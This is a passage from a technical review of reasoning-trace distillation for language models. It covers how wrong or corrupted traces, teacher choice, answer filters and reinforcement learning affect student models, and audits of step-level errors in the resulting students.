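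Tian and colleagues attribute this to the variety of the wrong traces. Right-answer traces tend to follow similar templates, while wrong ones contain many kinds of error. Students trained on the wrong traces remained less certain about each next word and explored more. But Qwen2.5-7B scored 65.6% after training on both kinds together, so a developer can get nearly the same benefit while keeping the right answers. In the reverse experiment, which trained on general-knowledge questions and tested on mathematics, the advantage shrank to about 2 points.

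Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, also found that adding wrong-answer traces helped. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 39,000 right-answer mathematics traces, then repeated the training with about 98,000 wrong-answer traces added. Training on the larger set gave better results outside mathematics, about as good as those from reinforcement learning.

However, scores on unfamiliar tests can be misleading. In another of their experiments, a student scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro, where random guessing would score about 10%. A score that low suggests that the student failed to give answers in the expected form. Some of the large differences outside mathematics could therefore come from how students present their answers.

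### Closeness to the student's own style

Training on human solutions does not always beat training on wrong-answer traces, so correctness is not all that matters. Chandra and colleagues suggest that human solutions do badly because their style is far from the student model's own. Their Gemma student's higher starting loss on human solutions is consistent with this explanation.

*Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) explains why this could matter. It calls a trace "reachable" if the student could plausibly have written each step itself. During training, the student predicts each step from the teacher's previous steps, but in use it has to continue from its own. Once it departs from the teacher's style, it is continuing from text unlike anything in its training data. If the chance of departing is 1% at each step, the chance of departing at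 least once in 100 steps is $1-0.99^{100}$, or about 63%.

This could also explain why the strongest teacher is often not the best one. In *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, teachers with 235 and 671 billion parameters often produced worse students than QwQ-32B, and teachers from a distant model family, such as GPT-OSS, often gave worse results. Hou and colleagues found that traces from a version of the student trained by reinforcement learning transferred better outside mathematics than traces from the stronger Qwen3-14B. The best training set in that comparison mixed 70% of the student version's traces with 30% of Qwen3-14B's, so staying as close as possible to the student was not ideal either.

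Chandra and colleagues tested the explanation more directly by having Gemma-2-27B-IT paraphrase the human solutions without changing their logic. Paraphrasing raised accuracy on MATH from 17% to 20% for the student with 2 billion parameters and from 30% to 37% for a student with 9 billion. The larger student scored lower, at 34%, when trained on the teacher's own traces that reached the right answer.

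The paraphrases were only slightly more predictable to the smaller student than the originals. Their perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a model, was 3.87, compared with 4.00 for the originals. The paraphrases may also have helped by matching the test format. In the published example, the paraphrase ends with the final-answer line specified in the test prompt, and the human solution doesn't.

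Wrong traces can also lower a student's accuracy when they are close to what it would write itself. Chandra and colleagues trained the smaller student on deliberately bad traces from the same teacher. Before training, the student's loss on these traces was about as low as on the right-answer ones. One problem is to find how many lemons make 4 gallons of lemonade if 24 lemons make 32 gallons. The answer is 3, but the trace multiplies by the square root of 24, divides by the cube root of 4, and reaches 9.26. The student's accuracy on MATH fell from 23% with no bad traces to 18% when they made up a quarter of the training set, 14% at half, 12% at three quarters and 8% when it was trained on nothing else. The untrained student had scored 12%.

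### Why some errors do more damage

The lemonade traces and the sugar trace all end in wrong answers, but most steps in the sugar trace are valid, while hardly any in the lemonade traces are. This difference explains much of the apparent contradiction. When a teacher tries to solve a problem correctly but gets the wrong answer, its trace often still shows a sound method in a style the student can easily learn. A planted error that carries through the solution makes the later results wrong too, and when the program plants it in every trace, the student never sees a correct version to compare it with.

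Li and colleagues also planted errors, but did not carry them through to later steps. They replaced individual digits with random ones, which produced statements like "1 + 1 = 3". The student model averaged 62.0% when trained on traces with 70% of digits replaced, compared with 66.3% when trained on unaltered traces. It scored 2.7% when all digits were replaced.

A little arithmetic shows why the collapse comes so late. If a fraction $c$ of the digits get a random replacement from 0 to 9, the correct digit appears in its place with probability

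$$(1-c)+\frac{c}{10},$$

and each wrong digit with probability $c/10$. At $c=0.7$, the correct digit appears 37% of the time and each wrong one 7%. A student that learns these frequencies and picks the likeliest digit will still be right. At $c=1$, all ten digits are equally likely and the training data no longer favour the correct one. The calculation ignores the effect of earlier corrupted digits on later predictions, but it fits the results well. Random errors largely cancel out across examples, while an operator that is wrong in the same way every time becomes the likeliest choice.

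Changing the order of the steps did more harm than changing most of the digits. When Li and colleagues shuffled all the steps in their traces, the average fell to 56.1%, about the same as without training. Replacing all the steps with steps from elsewhere lowered it to 44.5%. Their conclusion that the structure of a trace matters and the content of its steps has little effect is too general. The lemonade traces and the solutions in Misra and colleagues' experiment kept the appearance of step-by-step reasoning, and the students trained on them still got worse. Li and colleagues' student was also much larger and could already solve most of the test problems, so it had less mathematics to learn from the traces.

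### Recovery through reinforcement learning

Misra and colleagues went on to train every corrupted student by *reinforcement learning from checkable answers*, which rewards a model's own attempts when their final answers are correct. In the version they used, called GRPO, the student makes eight attempts at a problem. Each gets a reward $r_i$ of 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then makes an attempt more or less likely according to

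$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s},$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward of the eight attempts and $s$ is their standard deviation. If two attempts are right, each of them gets $+1.73$ and each wrong one gets $-0.58$. If all eight are wrong, no attempt stands out and the problem provides no useful signal.

After reinforcement learning, accuracy returned to about 60% at every level of corruption. Student models that had started from correct traces reached 60.71%, and the worst of the other 360 configurations finished within 1.83 points of that. Across all configurations, accuracy before reinforcement learning was almost uncorrelated with accuracy afterwards.

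A student with a low score can still succeed often enough to learn, which makes this result less surprising. If all problems were equally hard, solving 13.80% of them in two attempts would mean a success rate of about 7% per attempt, and eight attempts would include at least one right answer 45% of the time. The result is harder to explain for one configuration that scored almost zero after fine-tuning. That configuration may have paired correct traces with wrong answers, in which case the student mainly had to relearn the final line.

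Reinforcement learning without fine-tuning reached only 35.00% accuracy, so even corrupted traces were useful preparation. Misra and colleagues argue that fine-tuning taught the student the form of a solution, and reinforcement learning taught it to reason. To test this, they fine-tuned the student on a few three-line examples, some with nonsense sums such as 655 + 115 = 26. After fine-tuning on eight of these nonsense examples, reinforcement learning raised accuracy to 69.30%, well above the result for thousands of correct GSM8K solutions.

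With eight correct sums, the score was only 60.93%, but larger sets of correct sums did as well as the nonsense ones, so the gap is probably due to chance. Formatting also directly affected the score, because the grader accepted an answer only after a particular marker. The model trained without fine-tuning wrote poorly formatted solutions, which may partly explain its low score. With 32 attempts per problem instead of two, it solved 80.1%, less than ten points behind the others.

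Misra and colleagues suggest that developers may not need to filter every faulty step out of fine-tuning data if they check outcomes during reinforcement learning. They tested one small model on one set of school problems and measured only final answers.

The recovery also depended on correct reference answers, since the researchers corrupted the traces but used the original GSM8K answers for reinforcement learning. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tested the effect of wrong reference answers. Accuracy stayed well below that of models trained on clean answers, and none of five improved algorithms did better than ordinary GRPO. On AIME problems, models trained on the faulty answers began to decline after 400 steps, while the model trained on clean answers kept improving. If a language model supplies both the traces and the reference answers,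 its mistakes can therefore undermine the reinforcement learning that helped the students recover in Misra and colleagues' experiment.

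## Experiments that change the teacher or filter its answers

In those experiments, researchers planted errors or collected them on purpose. Developers more usually have to choose which model should write the traces and which of its traces to keep. To study this choice, researchers change only the teacher or the filter and keep the questions, the student and the training settings fixed.

### Stronger models that teach worse

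While building their OpenThoughts3 dataset, Guha and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B and Microsoft's Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus as teachers. For each teacher, they trained a Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct student on 31,600 examples. The table shows the students' scores in percent.

| Questions | Teacher | Code tests | Maths tests | Science tests | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | QwQ-32B | 29.5 | 58.7 | 44.6 | 44.2 |
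| Code | DeepSeek-R1 | 27.2 | 54.7 | 46.5 | 42.3 |
| Code | Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | 0.5 | 52.1 | 37.2 | 29.0 |
| Maths | QwQ-32B | 10.9 | 71.6 | 53.2 | 44.2 |
| Maths | DeepSeek-R1 | 14.9 | 64.8 | 46.7 | 41.6 |
| Maths | Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | 7.1 | 49.0 | 38.2 | 30.6 |

QwQ-32B was also the best teacher for science questions, although DeepSeek-R1 itself scores higher on several of these tests, leading by 9 points on one code benchmark and by 8 and 23 points on the two science benchmarks. QwQ-32B's lead as a teacher is larger than the standard errors can easily explain, but it did not extend to every subject. For example, students trained on DeepSeek-R1's mathematics traces did better at code than those trained on QwQ-32B's.

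The student in the third row scored 0.5% on programming but solved half of the mathematics problems, so it had probably learned to present its programs in a form that the graders couldn't use. This design can't separate the effects of format and style from those of correct reasoning, so QwQ-32B could have won the comparison even if its traces contained more false steps than DeepSeek-R1's.

Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison in *Data Recipes for Agentic Models* for agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer over many turns. Five teachers each produced 10,000 traces for training Qwen3-8B. The researchers tested the students on software repair and two sets of command-line tasks.

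| Teacher | SWE-Bench Verified (100 tasks) | OpenThoughts-TBLite | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.7 | 28.0% | 17.9% | 8.6% | 18.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 33.3% | 14.2% | 8.2% | 18.6% |
| GLM 5 | 33.0% | 14.3% | 7.5% | 18.3% |
| GLM 4.6 | 26.0% | 17.0% | 6.4% | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 21.7% | 10.4% | 3.8% | 11.9% |

Of the five teachers, OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex was the best at the tasks but the weakest teacher on all three benchmarks. The top three teachers are too close to rank with confidence. Raoof and colleagues rank GLM 4.7 first because they rescaled the benchmarks to count equally, but Kimi K2.5 has the highest plain average. Even the weakest teacher improved Qwen3-8B substantially, since the model averaged only 2.7% before training.

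How much a teacher's own ability matters seems to depend on the student. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* paired 11 teachers with five students on the same 5,000 mathematics problems. In the published scores, the rank correlation between teacher and student accuracy is about 0.5 for the largest student, Qwen-3-14B, and about zero for the smallest, Qwen-2.5-3B.

Their results also suggest caution about the OpenThoughts comparison, where QwQ-32B and the student both came from Alibaba's Qwen team. QwQ-32B beat DeepSeek-R1 as a teacher by 4.7 points when the student was Qwen-2.5-7B, but lost by one point when the student was LLaMA-3.1-8B. One Llama student is not enough to show that students learn better from a teacher in their own model family, and the best teacher for that student was another Qwen model, with only 4 billion parameters.

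### When the stronger teacher is better

Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026), in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, argue that the usual experiments exaggerate the capacity gap. They repeated an earlier comparison of teachers with its public code and data, and added the students' scores before training. In most configurations, training on either teacher's traces made the student worse. In those cases the comparison shows only which teacher does less damage, and a developer would get a better student by skipping the training.

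The earlier comparison also kept only problems that both teachers solved. This is a fair way to compare the quality of their traces, but it removes a strong teacher's main advantage, the ability to solve more problems.

Kajitsuka and colleagues then chose 15 reasoning tasks on which the teachers beat the untrained students by more than 30 points, and kept every trace with a right answer from each teacher. Training with teachers of 14 and 72 billion parameters reliably helped on 11 tasks. The smaller teacher had some advantage for the smallest students on eight of these. But the more accurate teacher produced students that were as good or better where the teachers differed greatly in accuracy. Most of the stronger teacher's advantage came from supplying more correct examples. These are mostly single runs on small test sets, so the results for individual tasks are uncertain.

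A much larger teacher can also make little difference. In *ScaleDiff* (2025), a Qwen teacher with 235 billion parameters produced only slightly better students than one with 8 billion on the same hard mathematics problems.

### Length and hidden reasoning

One explanation for the failures is that strong models solve problems too briefly for a small student to follow. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) directly tests this with two versions of Qwen3-8B as teachers. Both averaged about 59% accuracy, but the researchers had trained one to write shorter solutions. Its student scored 56.9%, compared with 59.0% for the other teacher's student. The students learned from the teacher's preferences for each token during reinforcement learning, so the effect on ordinary fine-tuning could differ.

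Raoof and colleagues also found that longer traces helped. Keeping only traces with at least five turns gave an average score of 19.9%, better than the other two filters they tried, and the gain remained when they matched the total number of tokens. In OpenThoughts, however, choosing the shortest mathematics answers instead of random ones lowered the mathematics score by only about a point, which is within the margin of error. A long trace may simply indicate that the task needed several steps.

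Some traces are short because the developer has withheld the reasoning. OpenAI generally shows users a summary of its models' reasoning instead of the full text, while GLM and Kimi are open-weight models whose reasoning anyone can record. The missing reasoning could explain why GPT-5.3-Codex was such a poor teacher, but Raoof and colleagues did not test this. A test would need to train one student on the full reasoning and another on the summaries, with everything else the same.

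Some evidence suggests that missing reasoning matters. *TraceForge* (2026) discusses an earlier method, Trace Inversion, which uses a model to reconstruct hidden reasoning. Students trained on the reconstructions did better than those trained on answers alone, and sometimes better than those trained on the original traces. Results in coding were weaker, apparently because the style and format didn't match. When students learn more from a reconstruction than from the original trace, the reason can't be that the reconstruction more faithfully records how the teacher solved the problem.

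### Traces the student can reproduce

Detail helps only if the student can learn to produce it. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) measures this by showing a student the first part of a correct trace and counting how often the student can finish the solution. A simpler measure is *surprisal*, the negative logarithm of the probability the student gives each token.

Low surprisal alone is a poor predictor of how well traces train a student. In the study with 11 teachers, traces from Mistral's Magistral-Small had an average surprisal of 0.55 for Qwen-2.5-7B and led to a score of 47.6%. Traces from Qwen-3-8B had a higher surprisal, 0.65, but led to a score of 52.0%. Traces from GPT-OSS-20B had the highest surprisal of the six sets in that comparison, 1.36, and led to a score of only 42.7%. The best traces seem to contain something new in a form to which the student already assigns a fairly high probability.

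The researchers try to capture this with the *rank-surprisal ratio*. If $s_k$ is the surprisal of token $k$ and $r_k$ is its place in the student's list of likely next tokens, the ratio for a trace is

$$\text{RSR}=\frac{\sum_k r_k}{\sum_k s_k},$$

and lower is better. Suppose a token is the student's second choice with a probability of 0.1. Its ratio is $2/2.30$, or 0.87. A token in 200th place with a probability of 0.0001 has a ratio of about 22, because the student hardly considers it. A first choice with a probability of 0.9 has a ratio of 9.5, because there is little left to learn. Across the five students, the ratio had an average rank correlation of 0.86 with performance after training. All of these tests were in mathematics.

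*Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (November 2026) applies a similar idea to corrections. The student attempts each problem five times. If any attempt is wrong, the teacher, DeepSeek-V3.2, receives a failed attempt and writes five corrections. Its instructions depend on how the student fails. If the student keeps giving the same wrong answer, the teacher addresses that mistake in several ways. If the wrong answers vary, the teacher writes a complete, structured solution. If the student is usually right, the teacher changes as little as possible.

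The method discards corrections with wrong final answers and keeps the one with the highest value of

$$\frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{i\in W}\log p_S(c_i\mid q,\,p,\,c_{<i}).$$

Here $p_S$ is the student's probability, $q$ is the problem, $p$ is the correct part of the failed attempt, and $c$ is the correction. $W$ covers only the first eight sentences of the correction, where the student has to depart from its mistaken reasoning. Later steps are easier to predict whichever correction the teacher wrote.

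The researchers compared this choice with two alternatives, using the same problems and, for each problem, one reasoning trace that reached the correct answer. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Training traces | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher's own solution | 75.9% | 78.1% |
| A random correct-answer correction | 76.6% | 79.0% |
| The correction easiest for the student to reach | 79.0% | 80.0% |

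Every trace in the table ends in the right answer, so answer correctness cannot explain the differences. The last two rows give the clearest evidence for reachability, because both draw on the same corrections. They differ by 2.4 points for one student and 1.0 for the other, in single runs. Changing the instructions had a larger effect. When the researchers used the same prompt for every kind of failure, the Llama student's average fell to 72.9%, below the result for the teacher's own solutions.

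This method selects familiar text, although other results show that familiarity alone predicts poorly. The two findings are compatible if every correction contains something the student needs to learn, because choosing the most familiar correction then makes that material easier to learn without removing it.

### Variety

The evidence on whether variety in a teacher's solutions helps students is mixed. In *Structural Rationale Distillation via Reasoning Space Compression*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that students learn better when the teacher solves similar problems in similar ways. They gave GPT-5.1 a small collection of solution plans to reuse and trained two student models on the results. One of them, Llama 3.1 8B, scored 48.8% on MATH, compared with 41.7% when the teacher structured its solutions freely.

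Most of that gain seems to come from the format and instructions rather than the reused plans. In a control experiment, the researchers kept the prompt and output format but removed the suggested plans. The number of distinct plans in the teacher's MATH traces rose from 868 to 5,210, and the student still scored 48.9%. On AQUA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems, removing the plans lowered the two students' scores by 1.0 and 2.5 points.

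*Towards Efficient CoT Distillation* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that varied traces for the same question can help. Without the step that removes near-duplicates, a student with 60 million parameters scored 15.0% instead of 22.8% on one arithmetic test, but its scores on three other tests did not change. The teacher was an OpenAI model from 2022, and such a small student may need different data from current students.

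### What answer filters change

Guha and colleagues tested answer filters by generating 63,200 answers, applying each filter, and drawing 31,600 examples from what remained. Training on randomly selected answers gave a mathematics score of 64.8%, compared with 61.4% for answers that a GPT model had verified and 65.6% for all 63,200 answers without a filter. Filters also brought no worthwhile gain in code and science, so the researchers omitted the filtering step.

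That filter relied on a model's judgment, while Yang and colleagues used the known answers to filter traces, removing 1,173 of 10,000 from AQUA (11.7%) and 2,518 of 10,000 from MATH (25.2%). The table shows the student models' average accuracy over ten runs.

| Training traces | AQUA, Llama 3.1 8B | AQUA, Qwen 3 1.7B | MATH, Llama 3.1 8B | MATH, Qwen 3 1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 67.5% | 74.8% | 48.8% | 59.7% |
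| Right answers only | 65.8% | 74.3% | 48.8% | 60.4% |

The largest change, a fall of 1.8 points on AQUA, amounts to fewer than five of the 254 test questions. With ten other random seeds, students trained on the filtered AQUA traces scored 68.4% and 75.2%, slightly above the unfiltered results in the table. Removing these traces therefore had no clear effect, even when they made up a quarter of the training set.

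Filtering mattered more in Yan and colleagues' experiments, where the teacher was much less accurate. As they raised the share of traces with correct answers, the students improved at first and then levelled off. Without the filter, the smallest student's score on SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems, fell from 11.3% to 5.7%.

On a puzzle about tracking shuffled objects, however, removing the filter raised the score from 82.2% to 89.3%. The teacher had solved only 50% of these puzzles, and guessing among their three options would solve 33%. If it reasoned soundly on a quarter of them and guessed on the rest, about half of its right answers would be lucky, so filtering for right answers couldn't do much good.

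Yan and colleagues also kept some traces in which the teacher had reached a wrong answer, but paired them with the correct answer. They kept such a trace if it raised the probability the student gave to the correct answer. This produced an average of 66.4% on four tests, compared with 65.4% using only right-answer traces. When they used the teacher's predicted answers as labels instead, the average fell to 62.5%. The correct final answer seems to have mattered more than a flawless trace, as it did in the experiments with planted errors.

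The cost of a filter depends on which questions it removes. Suppose half of the questions are easy and half are hard, and the teacher solves 95% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones. Filtering one trace per question leaves 62.5% of the traces, and the share of hard questions falls from 50% to

$$\frac{0.5\times0.30}{0.5\times0.95+0.5\times0.30}=24\%.$$

This loss can lower scores. In OpenThoughts, choosing questions that a model rated as difficult, or that drew long responses, improved scores by 4% to 6% over choosing at random. An answer filter shifts the selection toward easier questions instead. The paper on the November 2026 method suggests that this may partly explain why the method trails an earlier one on MATH, since it drops any problem the teacher fails to solve correctly.

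Developers can recover many hard questions by sampling the teacher again. With a 30% success rate per attempt, four attempts include at least one right answer 76% of the time. But this doesn't help with questions the teacher can't solve.

Filtering should therefore help most when the teacher is often wrong, answers are hard to guess, and enough traces remain to cover the hard questions. When the teacher is accurate, filtering removes few traces, and many of those may contain mostly valid steps.

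### Mixing teachers

Since no single teacher is best for every student, developers might do better by combining several. The study with 11 teachers tried this by collecting traces from different teachers for each problem and keeping the one with the lowest rank-surprisal ratio. For all five students, this worked better than the other selection methods the researchers tested.

A gain from pooling teachers could come just from having more attempts to choose from. *Distilling Long-CoT Reasoning through Collaborative Step-wise Multi-Teacher Decoding* (2026) controls for this by comparing combined traces from three different models with combined traces from QwQ-32B sampled at three levels of randomness. Only an advantage for the three models would show that different teachers add something that repeated sampling doesn't.

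The best teacher may also depend on the task. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) trained students with 0.6 billion parameters to summarize and classify articles. A small reasoning model produced the best student for summaries, which scored 75.1 against 71.0 for GPT-OSS-120B's student. In classification, GPT-OSS-120B's student led with 66.3, compared with 55.3 and 57.8 for the students of two smaller teachers. However, the service that used GPT-OSS-120B also generated extra training examples, so the choice of teacher may not fully explain its student's results.

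*Learning What to Imitate* (2026) compares training a student model, Qwen3-1.7B, on its own traces, a teacher's traces, and traces produced by mixing the two models' probabilities. On AIME 2024, the student had higher accuracy per attempt after training on its own traces than on the teacher's (11.1% against 8.7%). After training on the teacher's traces, it solved more problems at least once in 64 attempts (46.7% against 41.7%). The best mixture did better on both measures, with 11.5% and 50.0%. The test has only 30 problems, so the mixture's lead over the teacher's traces on the second measure is a single problem.

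## Audits of what students take over from their teachers

Researchers who compared teachers and filters judged each student almost entirely by its final answers. But a student can also take over a teacher's phrases, habits and preferences, which its answers may not reveal. Auditors look for these by examining what a student writes before and after distillation.

### A medical student model, step by step

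Jiang and colleagues audited the medical pipeline described earlier, with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the teacher and Qwen3-8B as the student. They tested the student on 1,273 held-out questions from the same exam collection.

Distillation improved the student by the usual measures. Accuracy rose from 72.9% to 76.3% with a single answer per question, and from 74.7% to 84.1% with the most common of 64 answers. The student's confidence also matched its accuracy more closely.

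The researchers then had Kimi-K2.6 judge one trace per question from each model, step by step. They call its prompt "style-blind" because it tells the judge to ignore tone and confidence. The table leaves out steps that the judge marked as uncertain.

| Who wrote the traces | Steps judged correct | Steps flagged as wrong | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student before distillation | 7,081 | 3,117 | 30.6% |
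| Student after distillation | 4,058 | 4,113 | 50.3% |
| Same student with a weaker teacher | 4,749 | 3,312 | 41.1% |
| Teacher | 5,700 | 1,194 | 17.3% |

After distillation, the judge flagged 50.3% of the student's steps as wrong, almost three times the teacher's share. The student also wrote fewer steps than before. The number of wrong steps rose by about a third, and the number of correct ones fell by more than 40%. The judge flagged a step if any claim in it was false, so the share of false claims would be lower than the share of flagged steps.

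Two clinicians labelled 450 steps, 150 from each of the teacher, the original student and the distilled student, without knowing which model had written them. After reweighting to match the full set of traces, one clinician's labels put the error rate at 22.8% for the original student and 35.8% for the distilled student, and the other's put it at 23.7% and 36.6%. The clinicians were more lenient than the judge, but both found a gap of about 13 points and rated the teacher's steps the most accurate. They read the same steps, so their agreement doesn't show that the estimate of the gap is precise. With simple random samples of 150 steps per student, the gap would have a margin of error of about 10 points.

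The original student often wrote numbered lists and the distilled one wrote smoother prose, so the researchers tested whether this change in style caused the gap. They had Kimi-K2.6 rewrite each model's steps in the other's format, and the gap remained. It also remained when they cut all traces into pieces of equal length and when they hid the answer key from the judge.

Evidence from other judges is weaker. GLM-4-32B and Hunyuan-A13B also flagged a larger share of the distilled student's steps, but they gave no verdict on more than half of all steps. If every undecided step counts as correct, the gap shrinks to 1.6 points for GLM and 0.25 for Hunyuan, but stays at about 18 points for Kimi, which rarely left a step undecided.

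The share of flagged steps also rose on the 784 questions that the student answered correctly both before and after distillation, from 22.1% to 37.5%. If another developer used this student as a teacher and kept only its solutions with correct answers, the same judge would probably flag more than a third of the steps in the new training set.

### Weaker teachers, shown answers and other students

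The researchers trained a second copy of the student on traces from Qwen3-14B, a weaker teacher. Voting accuracy rose only to 78.8%, but the judge flagged fewer steps (41.1%) than after training on DeepSeek's traces (50.3%). The damage from fine-tuning on a model's traces can therefore differ between teachers. The comparison can't show that the teacher's strength made the difference, because Qwen3-14B also belongs to the student's model family and probably wrote in a style more familiar to the student. Hunyuan's judgments showed almost no difference between the two students.

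A small part of the training data accounted for about a quarter of the rise in flagged steps. The researchers retrained the student without the 870 traces, 4.3% of the total, that the teacher had written after seeing the answer. In an audit of 500 questions, the average rise in flagged steps per question fell from 16.0 to 11.8 points. But the teacher saw the answer only when it kept failing, so these traces also covered some of the hardest questions. The difficulty of those questions may have contributed as much as showing the teacher the answer.

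The researchers repeated the audit with other students on sets of 500 questions. The accuracy figures here are for one trace per question.

| Student | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Flagged before | Flagged after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 71.6% | 74.4% | 29.7% | 49.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.6% | 80.8% | 31.5% | 37.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.8% | 84.2% | 22.8% | 30.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.8% | 73.6% | 31.2% | 45.5% |
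| Mistral-7B | 48.6% | 67.6% | 56.5% | 49.1% |

The two larger Qwen students had the same problem to a lesser degree. For Mistral-7B, by far the weakest student, distillation improved both the answers and the steps. Jiang and colleagues think this student had so much to learn that the teacher's traces helped throughout. The improvement in its steps may not be real, however, because the judge rated 14.9% of them uncertain after distillation and almost none before. If those steps count as errors, the error rate is about 57% both before and after distillation.

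The effect did not appear on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Training on that subject raised the student's accuracy from 92.6% to 94.6%, and the share of flagged steps fell from 9.2% to 8.6%. The original student already knew most of this material, and the explanations were short and closely tied to the answers. On grade-school mathematics, accuracy hardly changed and flagged steps rose from 6.7% to 11.3%, but there the teacher's own steps were slightly worse than the original student's.

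### Why a clean teacher can produce a student that makes more errors

The accuracy of the answers and of the steps can move in opposite directions because the two require different things of the student. The right letter only has to come up more often than each of the others to win a vote among four options. Before distillation, the right answer was the student's second most common choice on 196 of the 1,273 questions, and distillation moved it into first place on 123 of those. Over all questions, the vote changed from wrong to right 159 times and from right to wrong 40 times. Most of the votes that became right were therefore on questions where the right answer had already ranked second.

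A trace contains many more claims, and checking the option letter doesn't verify them. The teacher can rule out a disease by naming a mechanism because it has knowledge of that mechanism. The student learns to write the same kind of sentence but has to fill in the medical fact from its own knowledge. In the case described earlier, the distilled student confused diluting urine with concentrating it, although the student had assessed the same option correctly before distillation.

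Some invented numbers show how this could raise the error rate without a single false step in the training data. Suppose the student gets 15% of its general claims wrong and 40% of its detailed ones. If 20% of its claims are detailed, its error rate is

$$0.2\times0.40+0.8\times0.15=20\%.$$

If the student learns from the teacher to make 80% of its claims detailed, the rate rises to 35%, even if its knowledge has not changed. This would also explain why larger students were less affected, since they have learned more of the details.

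Jiang and colleagues proposed an explanation of this kind but did not establish the cause. They tested one alternative, that the distilled student picks an answer first and then invents support for it. They interrupted its traces at each step and measured the probability it gave to its eventual answer. Before any reasoning, this probability averaged 0.64 for the distilled student and 0.75 for the original, and the distilled student settled on an answer later than the original did, which counts against the alternative.

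The distilled student used words like "may" and "likely" about as often as before, and these words still marked the riskier steps within a trace. But the steps without them had also become less reliable, so a reader would get little warning of the change.

### Leaked answer phrases

A teacher that is shown the answer can also refer to it in its traces. Singh, Pathak and Singh (2026), in *Hindsight-Guided Rationale Distillation for Rare Disease Diagnosis*, gave 18,388 patient histories and their correct diagnoses to a teacher with 8 billion parameters. They told it to use the diagnosis explicitly only at the end of its reasoning. In one trace, about an 18-year-old with muscle weakness, the teacher went through the symptoms and then wrote that it thought "the ground truth is Nemaline myopathy".

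The student, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on these traces but saw only the patient histories. It still learned to write "ground truth is" followed by a disease, and did so in 33.9% of its outputs on 2,000 new cases. It named the wrong disease in 89.1% of those outputs and usually repeated that disease as its final diagnosis.

The researchers used a simple text filter to delete the phrase and the disease named in it from the same traces, then trained a second student on the filtered traces. This student wrote the phrase in only 3 of the 2,000 cases. Its accuracy was 19.6%, compared with 17.2% for the unfiltered student and 15.5% for the teacher without the diagnosis. The next table groups the cases by what the unfiltered student wrote, with counts calculated from the published rates.

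| Unfiltered student's trace | Cases | Unfiltered student right | Filtered student right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No phrase | 1,322 | 271 | 290 |
| Phrase with the right disease | 74 | 57 | 37 |
| Phrase with a wrong disease | 604 | 16 | 64 |
| Total | 2,000 | 344 | 391 |

The unfiltered student was right in 20.5% of the cases without the phrase and in 2.6% of those where the phrase named a wrong disease. The phrase can't explain the whole difference, because the second group's cases were harder and the filtered student also did much worse on them. Deleting the phrase gained 48 correct answers in that group and 19 among the cases without the phrase, but lost 20 where the unfiltered student had named the right disease.

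The net gain of 2.4 points is small, and Singh and colleagues trained each student only once. The task was also far too hard for these models. A keyword search that copied the diagnosis from the most similar training case was right 39.4% of the time. The result is still useful because the filter takes almost no work to apply. However, it removes only this wording, and the rest of each trace still comes from a teacher that had been given the answer.

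### Traces that a program can check

Medical audits depend on a judge's opinion. Researchers can avoid this by using artificial problems in which a program can verify every step. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) used iGSM, a generator of school-style word problems. A short problem might state that each manatee has 18 of one organ, that each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than that number, and that each manatee has as many of a second organ as there are manatees in a marsh, then ask how many organs the marsh has in total.

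To keep numbers small, iGSM does arithmetic modulo 23, so 23 becomes 0 and 24 becomes 1. There are 18 + 3 = 21 manatees, each with 21 + 18 = 39 organs, which becomes 16. The total is 21 × 16 = 336, which becomes 14. The checking program verifies the arithmetic and whether each step uses the right quantities. If a model adds 18 to the number of manatees instead of to the number of the second organ, it still gets 16, because both numbers are 21. The answer will be right, but the program rejects the trace.

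The researchers trained small models from scratch on problems with up to 15 operations. A model trained only on valid traces almost always wrote valid traces for problems of that size. On problems with 23 operations, it answered 58.0% correctly, and 31.6% of those correct answers came with an invalid trace. Just over half of these invalid traces contained no error of form or arithmetic, so a reader could find the fault only by comparing the trace with the problem. Since the model's training data contained no faulty reasoning, a student can produce invalid steps that it did not learn from a teacher.

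Other models were trained on *swapped traces*, in which each problem had its own correct answer but the trace of an unrelated problem. These models never wrote a valid trace, yet the main one answered 82% of familiar problems correctly. A model trained on answers alone got 87.6%, so the swapped traces seem to have contributed nothing, and the main swapped-trace model must have worked out the answers without them. It could do this only for short problems. At 15 operations it got 19.9%, close to the 15% it would have got by always answering zero, while the model trained on valid traces got 98.8%.

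However, traces can be useful without being valid. The researchers scrambled the words in the first 30% of each trace's sentences and left the rest intact. A model trained on these traces solved 74.9% of problems with 15 operations, three times the share for the model without traces. Yet the checking program rejected everything it wrote.

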